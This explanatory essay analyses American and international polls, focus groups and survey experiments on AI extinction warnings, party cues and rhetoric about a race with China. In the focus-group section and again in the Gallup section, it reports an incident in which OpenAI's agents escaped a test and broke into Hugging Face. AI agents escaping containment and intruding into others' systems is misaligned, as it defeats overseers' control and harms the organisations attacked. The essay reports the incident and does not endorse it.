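If distrust of the messenger were a major reason for rejecting warnings, we might expect people who reject one to mention it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey of 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction. The researchers sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

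| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

None of the reasons is about who issued the statement, though a few respondents did dismiss the people behind it. One questioned their competence, writing, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". But the participants seem to have judged the sentence alone, without seeing the list of scientists and company heads who had signed it. They might have said more about motives if they had seen Altman's name.

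Many respondents objected to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but they would not necessarily oppose a law. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), and many of those who gave this reason mentioned climate change. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons and may invent plausible ones when asked. The participants came from an online panel and were not a representative sample.

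Several of these objections are about matters of fact. Some respondents wrote that AI can only do what people program it to do. Others asked why anyone would need to worry before AI was capable of causing extinction. An example of AI doing something its developers did not intend might change their minds, even if a more respected speaker would not.

### Warnings from company heads, and an incident

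On 28 and 29 July 2026, Engagious, an American research firm, ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script argued that catastrophic risks deserved attention because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

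For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the researchers replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

One explanation is that the Hugging Face incident is easier to accept than Amodei's warning, which requires people to trust his judgement about systems that do not exist yet. People only have to believe that the incident happened, and OpenAI admitted it even though doing so was embarrassing. The incident is also evidence against the view that AI can only do what it is programmed to do. It may have made the larger claim that AI could cause extinction seem plausible without giving much direct evidence for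 it.

But the two rounds cannot show that the incident caused the change, because Engagious altered other parts of the script as well. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which participants liked much better. It also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction or Hollywood, which may have made sceptics less likely to object. There were also two or three weeks of news between the rounds, and people in the second round may have been easier to persuade from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people at random to scripts that differed only in the passage about the company heads or the incident.

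Engagious does not name its client or say how many people took part. It calls one script "pro-safety" and the other the "opposition", so the client probably wanted regulation. Focus groups usually have about ten people, so if there was one group of each kind per round, about 20 conservatives heard each version.

The result is also weak evidence of how people respond to company heads in general. The first script named all three men together, so conservatives may have trusted one and disliked the others. In both rounds, participants supported the proposed policies, such as government testing and compulsory incident reporting. In the first round they did so whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wanted only those policies might not have needed a credible warning of one. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

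### Are the warnings advertisements?

Some critics think company heads warn about AI in order to sell it. In their view, saying that a product could end the world suggests that it is powerful, and perhaps that only a few careful companies should build it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that this message is effective for raising money but frightens consumers, and cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively.

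Company heads make this accusation too. In spring 2026 Amodei repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic had unveiled a model it considered too powerful for general release. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Altman was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic is his main rival and he had himself signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Amodei has denied that warnings are the main reason for the public's low opinion of AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he blames "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. Amodei has an interest in this explanation because he issues warnings himself, but it is consistent with the polls on executives.

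The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are a sales pitch is that many of the people giving them have nothing to sell, and some have given up jobs or shares. Geoffrey Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them. Yoshua Bengio has spent his career in universities. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he treats the race between companies as a source of risk and lists the concentration of economic and political power among the dangers, which would be unlikely to help sell AI. Commenters on *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online discussion of the one-sentence 2023 statement,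 were pleased to find that its signatories included the philosopher David Chalmers and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, neither of whom was selling AI.

Giving up money to warn about AI is good evidence that someone is honest, but it is no evidence that they are right, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs. This evidence of honesty doesn't apply to the company heads, most of whom have grown richer while issuing their warnings. Some independent critics could also gain book sales, donations or a public role.

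Commercial interest probably explains part of what company heads say, especially when a warning accompanies a product launch, but it cannot explain the warnings as a whole. Even when a warning is commercially motivated, the danger may or may not be real. A locksmith who says burglaries are rising wants to sell locks, but police figures can show whether he is right.

### Do party figures divide opinion?

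A politician's warning also shows listeners which side he is on, a signal political scientists call a party cue. On issues that already divide the parties, people tend to adopt their own leaders' views and rely less on the arguments, according to research cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). If AI risk became such an issue, a warning from Bernie Sanders could persuade Democrats while making Republicans less likely to agree.

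So far, Democratic and Republican voters see the danger almost identically. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very risky for society, although they differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. They differ more about who should act. Tech Brew (2025) reports a Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. Republicans are usually more suspicious of federal regulators than Democrats are, so many of them were probably thinking of the president in charge. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively.

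Republicans also appear to be warming to AI. In a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026) in May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of it had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios suggests that Donald Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured his supporters, but also notes that younger voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports monthly data in which Republican support overtook Democratic support in December 2024, between Trump's election and his inauguration. It suggests that people may be happier with a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. If so, opinion could divide by party even if politicians said nothing about AI.

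Jobs could also explain some of the division. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, find that party differences in the use of AI mostly reflect people's education and work. Democrats and Republicans did not differ detectably in their expectations of losing a job to AI through 2025, but by early 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 percentage points that education and work did not explain.

A poll published by Demand Progress (2025), a left-leaning campaign group, comes closer to testing a party cue. The pollsters asked about a bill in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. When the question named no sponsor, 57% of Democrats sided against the bill. The pollsters then told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind it, and 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose it. Trump's name may explain the higher figure, but so may the change of question, since the second was about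 what Democratic leaders should do. The pollsters did not ask Republicans the second question.

Republican voters have not simply adopted the position of Republican leaders. When Congress considered a similar ban in June 2025, Trump voters opposed it by 44% to 23%, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). A third were unsure, and many may not have known what their party's leaders wanted. A year later, Trump signed an order asking developers to cooperate voluntarily. Within weeks, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

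Republicans also hear conflicting cues. In May 2026 Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies urged the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios. As long as prominent conservatives disagree in public, a Republican voter can support regulation without siding with the Democrats. That could change quickly if ambitious politicians exploit the existing partisan division. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study that found beliefs about AI are already loosely tied to party.

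A partisan split would probably start with policy. In 2022 and 2023, Republican and Democratic local officials held similar views of AI's effects, but Republicans were less willing to support regulation. A warning from a party figure may therefore do little harm when it describes the danger, but more when it asks for a particular law. Both Bannon and Susan Rice signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, so voters could not easily assign it to either party. An experiment could test whether such a pairing persuades more people than a scientist alone would.

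## What does talk of a race with China do to support for regulation?

A voter can believe the warnings about AI and still oppose a law because she thinks it would help China. Companies and politicians have made that argument for years. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." Wang later joined Meta, and in November 2026 he asked the industry to stop treating superintelligence as inevitable.

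He may not have changed his mind, because the idea of a race can lead to two opposite conclusions: that a country has to win and domestic rules would slow it down, or that the race endangers everyone in it and the competitors need an agreement.

### A contest to win

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race with China to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon used the idea to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill, which the governor later vetoed,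 addressed catastrophic risks and would have required safety tests on powerful models. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in support of proposals including new data centres and looser copyright rules.

Beyond safety, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has found the argument about a race with China in debates about antitrust, data privacy and government support for AI. Rivalry with China is very unlikely to favour technology companies' position on all of these questions, so the companies have probably often added the argument to a case they were already making.

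The argument that America must beat China can also work against the companies. Joe Biden's officials used it to justify restricting exports of advanced chips to China from October 2022. Nvidia, which makes the chips, and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, later used it to argue for selling more of them abroad, saying America would win if the world ran on American technology. Someone who wants to beat China can also support strict rules on how companies protect their models from theft.

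Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, as the article discloses.

### A danger to share

Scientists who ask for a pause or a treaty usually emphasize cooperation between countries instead of a race. In a 2018 paper, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that even if no AI race was under way, talking about one could make countries more hostile to each other, discourage careful discussion of policy and start a real race. They treated the dangers of an actual race, and of somebody winning one, as separate problems. They wanted people to talk about AI as something countries could develop together for everyone's benefit.

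This worry has a precedent. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was ahead, but the belief in a "missile gap" helped to justify building many more missiles.

The paper's warning is a problem for people who campaign against the race, because they spread the belief that there is one. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals a model from the leading American company. A viewer could conclude that both countries should slow down, or that the United States should guard its models better and develop AI faster.

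*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defends the second version, arguing that a country that races may lose to its rival, provoke a war, or help to build AI that neither side can control. War becomes more likely because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge the other's strength. A government might also strike first if it fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. The paper recommends that the United States improve safety both on its own and with other countries.

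They also think that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. Transformer gives some evidence for this. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project.

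But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government can change its plans, especially if it sees a rival racing. Published plans also may not show what a government is doing in secret. The evidence is a good reason to doubt that China is already racing to superintelligence, but a weaker reason to assume it never will.

### Would weaker rules help to win?

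In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that a country should try to stay ahead, then asks whether weaker rules would help. He says the belief that they would, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that a less regulated country is safer.

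He rejects all three arguments. On the durability of a lead, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. On security, he argues that deregulation exposes a country to cyberattacks and disinformation, makes it easier for small groups to develop biological weapons, and eventually encourages companies to release systems they cannot control. If every country reasons this way, they all end up less safe.

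Those who invoke the race reply that the rivalry is real and that restraint by one side could give the other an advantage. Dario Amodei has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. Both have a financial interest in AI (Aschenbrenner soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres), but they could still be right. If the United States stopped and China carried on, Americans might still face a dangerous system, with less say over how it was built.

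Abiri's figures on the performance gap can support either side. He argues that a lead of only a few months is not worth much, but a country with so short a lead could also lose it through a short delay. His argument is strongest if AI spreads like most software and everyone soon catches up. It is weaker if, as Aschenbrenner expects, the first country to automate AI research pulls away too quickly for anyone to catch it. People who take superintelligence most seriously therefore have more reason than others to fear both losing the race and winning it carelessly.

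Most of the evidence that rules do not slow innovation comes from industries other than AI. Much of the research Abiri cites concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding better supports the claim that good rules do little harm than the claim that they help.

The strength of the objection about competition with China also depends on the rule. Requiring an American company to report accidents to a government agency, or making it liable for a chatbot that harms children, would hardly delay it, so the objection is weak. The objection is much stronger against an American law that halted the training of more powerful models while China kept going, because the law's purpose would be to slow American companies.

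People who object to US regulation because of China may still want an international agreement rather than no rules. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that some conservative men in its dial tests worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. These were probably only a handful of people, but their position is consistent, since they objected to the United States acting alone.

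### An experiment from 2018

The best test of how these messages affect people is now eight years old. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe describe a survey experiment in which 2,000 Americans read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three additional messages:

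- **Stay ahead.** The government should invest much more in AI, particularly for the military. A leaked memo by a national security official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- **Risk of war.** Countries that race may use military AI that they cannot control, with catastrophic results. Elon Musk called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** This group read the same warning, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers could create it for the good of the world.

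Participants then gave their opinion of two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example through common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. These percentages come from the answers GovAI (2019) published with the questionnaire. The remaining participants were neutral or did not know.

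| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Stay ahead | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| Risk of war | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that the messages did little to change people's preferences, except that the message about war reduced agreement with investing in military AI. The share who agreed fell by 3.3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. They report this as a 27% reduction in agreement, which makes the effect sound much larger than it was.

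The 27% is the difference between two groups' average scores. The researchers scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and assigned the overall average to people who did not know. The average was about 0.613 in the control group and 0.446, or 27% lower, in the group that read about war. But the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.613 and 3.446, a difference of less than 5%.

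The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers made six comparisons with the control group. Another reason for caution is that the message with Hawking's quotation contained the same explanation of how a race could lead to catastrophe, yet did not reduce support for military investment. If the effect was real, it must have come from Musk's quotation, either because he mentioned a world war or because of who he is.

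The contest message did no better. People who read that America should stay ahead supported military investment no more than the control group did. The control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can compare ways of describing a race but cannot measure the effect of hearing about one at all. The results are also only indirect evidence about support for regulation, because neither policy was a rule for American companies.

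Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who warn about an arms race need to explain the trade-offs between policies. Many participants saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05 (GovAI, *Appendix C*), where −1 would mean that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other, and zero that the two were unrelated. Among participants who read about the risk of war, it was −0.12, so even they mostly treated the policies as compatible.

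The researchers suggested testing articles or videos that explain how investing in military AI makes cooperation less likely. The idea is sensible, but none of their own messages made this argument, so the experiment does not show that explaining the trade-off would work. Some participants may also have understood this argument and disagreed with it. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control after building enormous arsenals, and someone who remembers this may think that a strong country gets a better agreement.

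*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal test in which about half of 42 people imagined being a US president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. All 42 then estimated the chance of various kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The title gives the author's tentative conclusion, but about 21 people in each group is too few to support it, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. The estimates also don't show whether people wanted the countries to cooperate.

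Repeating the study would be especially useful now because far more people have used AI and heard about the race, some probably from influencers paid to warn about China.

### Do people want to lead, or to be safe?

Most Americans say they want both AI regulation and a US lead over China in AI. Polls can seem to contradict each other because respondents had to choose between the two in only some of them.

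RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, who rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). 72% chose 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10. RAND, a research institute that funded the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts, concluded that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. The question does not support that conclusion because it did not compare AI with other priorities or mention trade-offs.

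*What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June by Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that takes no position on policy. In the survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. These results look less enthusiastic than RAND's, but they don't show that enthusiasm fell after RAND's survey. A rating of 6 out of 10 in RAND's survey is probably closer to "somewhat" than to "very" important, and adding Pew's "somewhat" group brings its total to 77%, close to RAND's 72%.

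Talk of a race with China probably appeals most to older people and Republicans. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over said leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The figures were 54% for Republicans and 34% for Democrats, including people who leaned towards each party.

RAND also found that people who said they were familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. It suggests that this worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, explaining AI better is unlikely to reduce the worry.

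Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if they potentially gave China the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though they were less supportive than Democrats.

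The firm's earlier survey, of 2,299 voters in March 2025, is more revealing because it asked the same people about both goals. A majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Most Republicans wanted those stricter rules. In April 2026, Swartz claimed only that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Support among Republicans may have fallen, or naming China in the question may have put some of them off.

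A June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans found a similar preference for caution, but its wording made caution more attractive. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, conducted the poll. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents could choose it for national security as well as safety.

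In another question from the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage in the race to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Under the question's wording, the United States would keep its advantage and use it to enforce the restrictions, so people could choose them without giving up the lead. The poll is good evidence that few voters wanted speed for its own sake, but weaker evidence that they would accept falling behind.

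*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members want stronger copyright protection from AI. More respondents supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But respondents could agree with both, so the totals do not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

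The table sorts the main questions by what people had to give up.

| Poll | What people considered | Cost of choosing safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important US leadership in AI is | None stated | 72% gave 6 or more out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important US leadership in AI is | None stated | 43% extremely or very important |
| Human Artistry Campaign, March 2026 | Guardrails and US leadership | None stated | Guardrails more popular |
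| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful approach or the fastest one | Perhaps not being first | 75% of each party chose care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules or keeping the lead | Potentially losing the lead to China | A majority chose stricter rules |

Suppose that 70 out of 100 voters value American leadership and 80 want stricter rules. At least 50 must want both, because the two groups add up to 150. If exactly 50 do, then 30 want only the rules and 20 want only leadership. If a pollster makes everyone choose between the two, the rules win a majority when at least 21 of the 50 who want both put the rules first. A politician could truthfully cite the 70 who value leadership, and a campaigner the majority who would risk losing the lead for stricter rules.

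The Change Research result should also be read with caution because its question described a lead that America might lose, and many people do not think America has one. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and a third were unsure. Some of the voters who were willing to lose the lead may have thought it was already gone, in which case they would have seen little to lose from stricter rules.

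People outside the United States also hold this belief. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a survey by the consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of the countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States on AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, Americans rated the two countries more evenly. About 53% of those who rated China's AI research called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those who rated America's.

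These polls don't measure how much a warning about China reduces support for regulation. That would take a survey experiment in which only one group was told that a law might put China ahead. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, reports that the threat of China taking the lead can soften support for restrictions, but that rapid development remained a minority position, which agrees with the other polls. The threat probably reduces support for regulation, but not by enough to make most people prefer speed.

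A real campaign might have a larger effect than a clause in a survey question. Change Research described losing the lead as a possibility, but opponents of a law would call it a certainty and could add what they expect China to do with the lead. Supporters would reply, and might also point out that the law applied only to products for children. It is hard to judge from a single question how voters would respond after weeks of this.

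### Safety or innovation in seven countries

A larger experiment made people choose between safety and innovation without mentioning China. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms made the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally.

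This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature of a proposal affects people's choices while the other features vary. Suppose one proposal offers safety rules written by firms, and the other offers innovation rules written by a government. A single choice between them does not show whether the purpose of the rules or who writes them made the difference. But over many thousands of choices, safety appears equally often with governments and with firms, so the influence of who writes the rules cancels out.

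Participants chose proposals for safety about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates their preference, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, participants must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gap between governments and firms, or between international and national rules. It was similar whether the proposals concerned AI at work, in policing or in war.

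Participants chose safety in most of those pairs, but they chose innovation in about four out of ten. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, even though American politicians talk the most about winning the race. But strengthening innovation is a milder goal than beating China, and Americans could choose safety without having to imagine a rival taking the lead.

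The preference for safety was weaker in India and China. In China the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.072). It became significant without the weights that adjust each sample to match the country's population, so Chinese participants probably had a weak preference rather than none. They still supported regulation, with an average of 5.59 out of 7, the highest of the seven countries.

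The researchers suggest that people in China and India care more about growth because their countries have large AI sectors and are less developed. The size of the sector cannot be the main reason, because America's is larger and Americans strongly preferred safety. Optimism about the technology may matter more. In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, 80% of Chinese students agreed that AI would do more good than harm. But students are not typical of the population, and people in China may be cautious about what they tell pollsters.

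The results on international rules are less encouraging for supporters of a treaty to slow the race, which would need both China and the United States. Chinese participants preferred national regulation to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Participants in the other five countries preferred international regulation. But the proposals were described only as "international", with no indication of whether the rules would bind China and the United States equally, which was the condition the conservative men in the dial tests cared about.

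## Has public opinion moved since 2023?

Two 2026 polls on the pace of AI cannot show whether opinion has changed, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and sampled different groups. In January, 59% of registered voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said it was developing too fast. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare.

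A few pollsters have repeated their questions about concern over AI. The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* repeats a question about worry. YouGov asked in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and MarketingProfs reports a later wave. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans about support for regulation in nearly the same words as an earlier Monmouth University poll. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks salience by asking people to name the country's biggest problem in their own words.

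| What people said | Pollster | Earliest | In between | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021) | 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Extremely or very worried about AI | Fox News | 56% (late 2023) | | 63% (Dec 2025) |
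| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% (April 2023) | 36% (late 2024) | rose during 2025 |
| A federal agency should regulate AI | Monmouth, then Rethink Priorities | 55% (Jan 2023) | | 70% (April 2023) |
| Technology is the most important problem | Gallup | under 0.5% (Jan 2026) | 1% (April), under 0.5% (July) | 1% (Sep 2026) |

Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has barely changed since. Gallup's fell after 2023, then rose eight points between 2025 and 2026, returning to its 2023 level. Concern about extinction also fell after 2023, although YouGov (2025) found it had risen again since March 2025. YouGov ran its first wave within weeks of the pause letter, when concern may have been unusually high.

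The word "concerned" also suggests more worry about AI than other survey answers show. In the same month that 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

### Support without salience

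Most Americans already supported regulating AI before the best-known warnings about it appeared. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, a Harris-MITRE poll put support at 82%. In early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said "too little".

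It is much harder to say whether support has grown. The rise from 55% to 70% in the table spans the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, but differences between the Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls could easily account for those 15 points. The same polls differed by 39 points on whether AI would do more good than harm, with 9% saying so in Monmouth's and 48% in Rethink Priorities'. Opinion cannot have changed that much in three months. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities had offered more possible answers.

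People who want regulation don't necessarily expect it to work. RealClearPolling reports that 39% of respondents were confident in 2023 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 36% in 2026.

AI remains a low priority for the public, however. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025 people in five countries ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The incidents of summer 2026 mostly did not change this, at least in the United States. Gallup (2026) found that fewer than 0.5% of 1,200 adults named technology as the country's most important problem between 1 and 19 July, just before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the same poll, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. The share naming technology was 1% in August and September.

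Gallup has no category for AI alone, so the 1% may include people worried about other technology. It may also miss people who fear losing their jobs to a chatbot and simply answer "jobs". But only 1% answered unemployment in July, so that group is unlikely to be large. The environment, including climate change, was also at 1% in July, so a low figure doesn't mean that nobody cares about an issue.

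People express far more concern about AI when pollsters name it than when they have to raise it themselves. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 77% of voters in May 2026 called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In a Gallup poll the same month, fewer than 0.5% of respondents mentioned technology unprompted.

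Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults about their economic worries, conducted from 28 September to 4 October, after a summer of incidents. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, about the same share as for people being unable to find work (48%). More were very concerned about petrol and energy prices (74%) and the price of food and consumer goods (73%).

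Part of the reason may be that people feel unable to influence AI. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. One of them, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to replace him, told a reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

### Do people who see more risk want stricter limits?

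In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave to the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey between May and July 2023.

The researchers measured perceived risk as a person's average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements. One was that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The other three were that robots or AIs might harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. The researchers measured support for slowing AI down by combining answers about public campaigns and government regulation, and support for a ban by combining answers about AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI.

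They then used regression to estimate how closely two answers go together among people who are alike in other measured ways, such as age, income and politics. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI down | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
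| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |

People who scored one standard deviation (1.62 points) higher on perceived risk tended to score 0.59 standard deviations (about 0.96 points) higher on support for a ban. Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of both outcomes. Adding it to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 20–28% to 46%.

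The survey can't show that warnings create support for a ban. Someone who already wants AI banned may agree that it is dangerous because that justifies the ban. Or a general dislike of new technology may lead people both to see risks and to want limits. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which would raise both scores. Bullock and colleagues checked for problems of this kind and found nothing alarming, but they say such checks are not definitive.

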